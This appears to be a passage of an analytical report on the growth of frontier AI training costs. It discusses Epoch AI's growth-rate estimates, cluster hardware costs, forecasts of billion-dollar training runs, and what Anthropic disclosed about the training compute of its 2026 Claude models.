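The treatment of equity also matters for Anthropic. The company had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but Tully gives an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, which excludes equity pay and other noncash charges. The difference of about $2.3 billion is a quarter of the compute expense, though it includes more than research staff pay.

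Dividing a company's compute expense by the number of models it released wouldn't give the cost of training one model. Many experiments contribute to several models, and part of each year's spending goes to models that will appear later or not at all. Some of the money may also pay for idle chips, since about 70% of Anthropic's $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, by value, can't be cancelled.

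Growth in a company's total compute spending does not mean that each model has become more expensive by the same factor. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but that money also covers serving its users. In 2024, the final training run of GPT-4.5 accounted for about 6% of the company's compute spending.

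## How fast costs have grown and whether billion-dollar runs have arrived

The growth rate of 2.4 times a year is the slope of a straight line. Cottier and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's cost against its release date, for all 41 models, and fitted the line that came closest to the points:

log₁₀(cost) = constant + 0.38 × release date in years

On a logarithmic scale, a cost that grows by the same factor every year follows a straight line. Here each year adds 0.38 to the logarithm, which multiplies the cost by 10^0.38, or 2.4. At that rate costs double about every nine and a half months. (The title of a web summary by Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, implies a faster rate, about 2.8 times a year.)

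The 90% interval for the growth rate is 2.0 to 2.9 times per year, and the difference compounds. Over seven years, costs would rise 128-fold at the lower rate and about 1,700-fold at the higher one. Individual models' costs also scatter widely around the trend line. In Epoch AI's cost table, Google's chatbot Meena cost $200,000 to train in January 2020, and GPT-3 cost $2 million four months later.

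### How much the method and the choice of models matter

Cottier and colleagues repeated the fit with rental prices, and again without the models trained on TPUs.

| Estimate | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval | Variation explained by release date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amortized method | 41 | 2.4 | 2.0–2.9 | 58% |
| Cloud-price method | 36 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.1 | 66% |
| Amortized method, no TPUs | 22 | 3.0 | 2.4–3.7 | 77% |

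Using rental prices gives higher cost estimates but nearly the same growth rate. An error that multiplies every model's cost by the same factor doesn't affect how fast costs grow. For the same reason, the growth rate stayed about the same when Cottier and colleagues varied the depreciation rate and the assumed dates of delivery and training.

Excluding models trained on TPUs makes the trend line steeper, and the difference is statistically significant. (The slope is about 2.95, which is rounded in the paper to 3.0 in one place and 2.9 in another.) One likely reason is that this removes two early outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. These Go-playing programs, which Google's AI lab DeepMind trained on TPUs, cost about half a million dollars each in 2017, far more than most models of the time. Removing them lowers the early end of the line.

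The growth estimate also depends on how frontier models are selected. Using the top 3, 5 or 20 models by training compute instead of the top 10 gives similar growth. Selecting models by how far they lie above the long-run compute trend shows slower growth, but Cottier and colleagues think this is misleading because that rule excludes many earlier models.

Cottier's earlier study for Epoch AI, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), shows how much the choice of systems can affect the estimated growth rate. Across 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022, costs grew about 3.1 times a year (0.49 orders of magnitude). Across the 25 "large-scale" systems since late 2015, they grew only 1.6 times a year (0.2 orders of magnitude). The large-scale selection favoured outliers, and the AlphaGo programs raised costs at the start of the period. Cottier pointed out that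 the two rates could not both continue for long, because ordinary systems would soon cost more than the largest ones.

### Compute growth and hardware prices

A newer figure from Epoch is higher. Its dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year, alongside growth in training compute since 2020. Epoch AI doesn't give an interval for this figure, but there is a simple way to check it:

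growth in cost ≈ growth in training compute ÷ growth in computation per dollar

Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of 3.4 times a year, close to the published figure. The two rates cover different periods, but using the older hardware rate of 1.38 only raises the result to 3.6. The uncertainty in compute growth matters more, since Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year corresponds to cost growth of 2.7 to 4.0 times a year.

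The same check works less well for the 2.4 figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an estimate that the compute of the largest models grew 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024. Dividing by 1.38 gives cost growth of 3.0 times a year. For costs to have grown only 2.4 times a year, computation per dollar would have had to improve about 1.75 times a year. The switch to shorter number formats, which the 1.38 leaves out, could explain some of that extra improvement. Google's cheap TPUs may explain some of the rest, since cost growth is also 3.0 when they are excluded.

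The 2.4 figure covers models of every kind since late 2015, including game-playing programs, and is based on a separate cost estimate for each. The 3.5 figure appears to cover only language models since 2020. A rate of about 3 would be compatible with both sets of evidence, given their uncertainty.

### The cost of clusters

The cost of the machines themselves has grown more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses a dataset of about 500 systems and fits a trend to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten by performance when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 2.1. The most expensive was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

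The study offers two explanations for the gap between this rate and 2.4. One is that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, so each run uses up more of its cluster's value. This alone is enough to explain the gap, since 1.9 times 1.4 is about 2.7. The other is the rising cost of research staff, but that can't explain the gap because the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and electricity.

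A third reason is probably that the dataset includes government supercomputers such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which already cost about $200 million and led the field in 2019. Performance grew by a factor of 2.7 a year for the leading company-owned systems, but only 1.9 for public ones. Cottier and colleagues looked only at hardware used to train frontier models and found that its acquisition cost grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.0.

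Even that figure isn't fully consistent with the others. Cottier and colleagues cite training time growing by a factor of 1.2 a year, and dividing 2.4 by 1.2 gives acquisition-cost growth of only 2.0. They attribute the difference to the different models in each analysis. The figures for computation agree better. The performance of the largest company-owned systems, measured using each chip's fastest number format, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 for longer runs gives 4.2, the same as the growth in training compute.

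### Forecasts of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023. At a growth rate of 2.4 times per year, the cost would multiply by about 28 over the 3.8 years to January 2027, reaching $1.1 billion. On this path, the record would have passed $1 billion in mid-November 2026.

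The projection applies the growth rate for frontier models as a group to the cost of the most expensive one, GPT-4. GPT-3.5, released less than four months before GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2, released two months after it, each cost about $5 million. The forecast therefore assumes that another model will be as far above its contemporaries in cost as GPT-4 was.

| Basis of the projection | Starting cost | Growth per year | Cost in January 2027 |
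| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amortized trend | $40 million, March 2023 | 2.4 | $1.1 billion |
| Lower end of its interval | $40 million, March 2023 | 2.0 | $560 million |
| Upper end of its interval | $40 million, March 2023 | 2.9 | $2.3 billion |
| Cloud-price trend | $79 million, March 2023 | 2.5 | $2.6 billion |
| Cottier's 2023 forecast | $380 million, start of 2025 | 1.6 | $950 million |

The cloud-price trend would have reached $1 billion around the end of 2025, so Cottier and colleagues acknowledged that costs might reach that level earlier than in their main projection.

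Cottier's January 2023 forecast assumed much slower growth, of 1.6 times a year, because he expected developers to become less willing to keep multiplying their budgets. He based both the rate and the starting point partly on judgement, and his 90% interval for the starting point ran from $55 million to $1.5 billion. The high starting point offsets the slow growth, so his forecast for 2027 is close to the later one, but the two diverge afterwards. At his rate, spending on a single run would reach $233 billion, 1% of US economic output in 2021, in about 2040.

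Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected billion-dollar runs much sooner. In an April 2024 interview with the *New York Times*, he said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year, and up to ten billion within the following two years. Cottier and colleagues interpreted the first figure as an amortized cost. No public estimate for a 2024 model comes near a billion dollars. The most expensive 2024 model in Epoch's cost table is Llama 3.1 405B, at $50 million. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 and may have trained largely in 2024, comes closer, at about $400 million.

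### The record since GPT-4

Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest training cost in Epoch's database up to July 2026. It shows a roughly tenfold increase since GPT-4, whereas the trend of 2.4 times a year would have produced an 18-fold increase. Taken alone, this suggests that costs have grown more slowly than the trend.

But the most expensive model in the December 2, 2026 version of Epoch's cost table, Grok 4, was released on July 9, 2025, a year before the chart ends. It cost $500 million, 12.5 times as much as GPT-4 had 2.3 years earlier, so costs grew about threefold a year between the two models. Grok 4 was well above the trend, which would have given about $300 million by that date. Cottier's 2023 forecast implied about $480 million for July 2025, though its interval was so wide that the close match is partly luck.

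The table contains no model newer than Grok 4. If nothing more expensive had appeared by December 2026, costs would have grown by an average factor of 2.0 a year since GPT-4, at the lower end of the interval for the trend.

Such a pause would not be unusual. The record training cost barely rose between December 2019, when OpenAI Five (a program that played the video game *Dota 2*) cost $4 million, and November 2022, when GPT-3.5 cost $5 million. GPT-4 then raised it eightfold in less than four months. From OpenAI Five to Grok 4, the record grew by a factor of 2.4 a year on average, even though it barely changed for more than half of that time.

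The missing data are a bigger problem. Grok 4 is the only model in the table released after August 2024, so the table contains almost no evidence about the past two years. It also omits GPT-4.5, which would have held the record before Grok 4 and split the jump from Llama 3.1's $50 million to $500 million into two steps. The table could be missing a more expensive model from 2026 too.

The Grok 4 estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI based the figure of 246 million chip-hours on what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, drawing on company statements that were often vague. At $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, the run cost about $490 million. The amortized method, which includes the cost of 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, gave the same result. This agreement is little evidence that the chip-hour figure is right, because both methods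 use it. Cottier and colleagues allow for errors of a factor of three or four in estimates for single models, so Grok 4 could already have cost more than a billion dollars.

There is no good evidence of a billion-dollar final run by December 2026, but one could well have happened. With experiments and failed attempts included, the computing behind Grok 4 would cost about $1.1 billion, even using the modest factor of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used. The largest clusters have cost more than a billion dollars to buy for some time, as Colossus shows.

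### Anthropic's smaller runs

Some leading models have cost far less to train than the record. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had put the cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. That is about the same as the amortized estimate for GPT-4, a much weaker model released two years earlier.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. That limit includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post.

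To convert 10²⁶ FLOP into dollars, suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The run would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, or about $210 million at $3, which is closer to H100 rental prices in September 2026. As a rough check, Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $490 million, so a fifth of that compute would cost about $100 million at the same rate. The conversion is approximate for Anthropic, which trains on several types of chip and may pay less than the market price.

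The final training runs for most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore probably cost less than $140 million each, and some much less. At rental prices, that is less than twice the cost of GPT-4. Under the same assumptions, a billion-dollar run would need about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seven times the limit that most of these models stayed below.

Anthropic says better algorithms have replaced some of the compute. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said much of the recent progress came from algorithms rather than additional compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article. He also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. If so, other companies may have spent considerably more on comparable models.

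This is some evidence that the pause after Grok 4 is real, at least at one leading company. It doesn't show that Epoch's cost estimates are too high, because the cost table contains no Claude models. But it suggests caution about estimates based on a model's abilities or on the size of its developer's clusters. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in their initial training. After the announcement, he considered a figure about four times lower.

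Because of the word "most", Anthropic's statement is also consistent with its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov points out. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov's example figure, the run would have cost about $420 million at $2 per chip-hour, close to the cost of Grok 4. Nesov also says that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of a larger model until January 2027, and guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the same price, that would cost about $2.1 billion.
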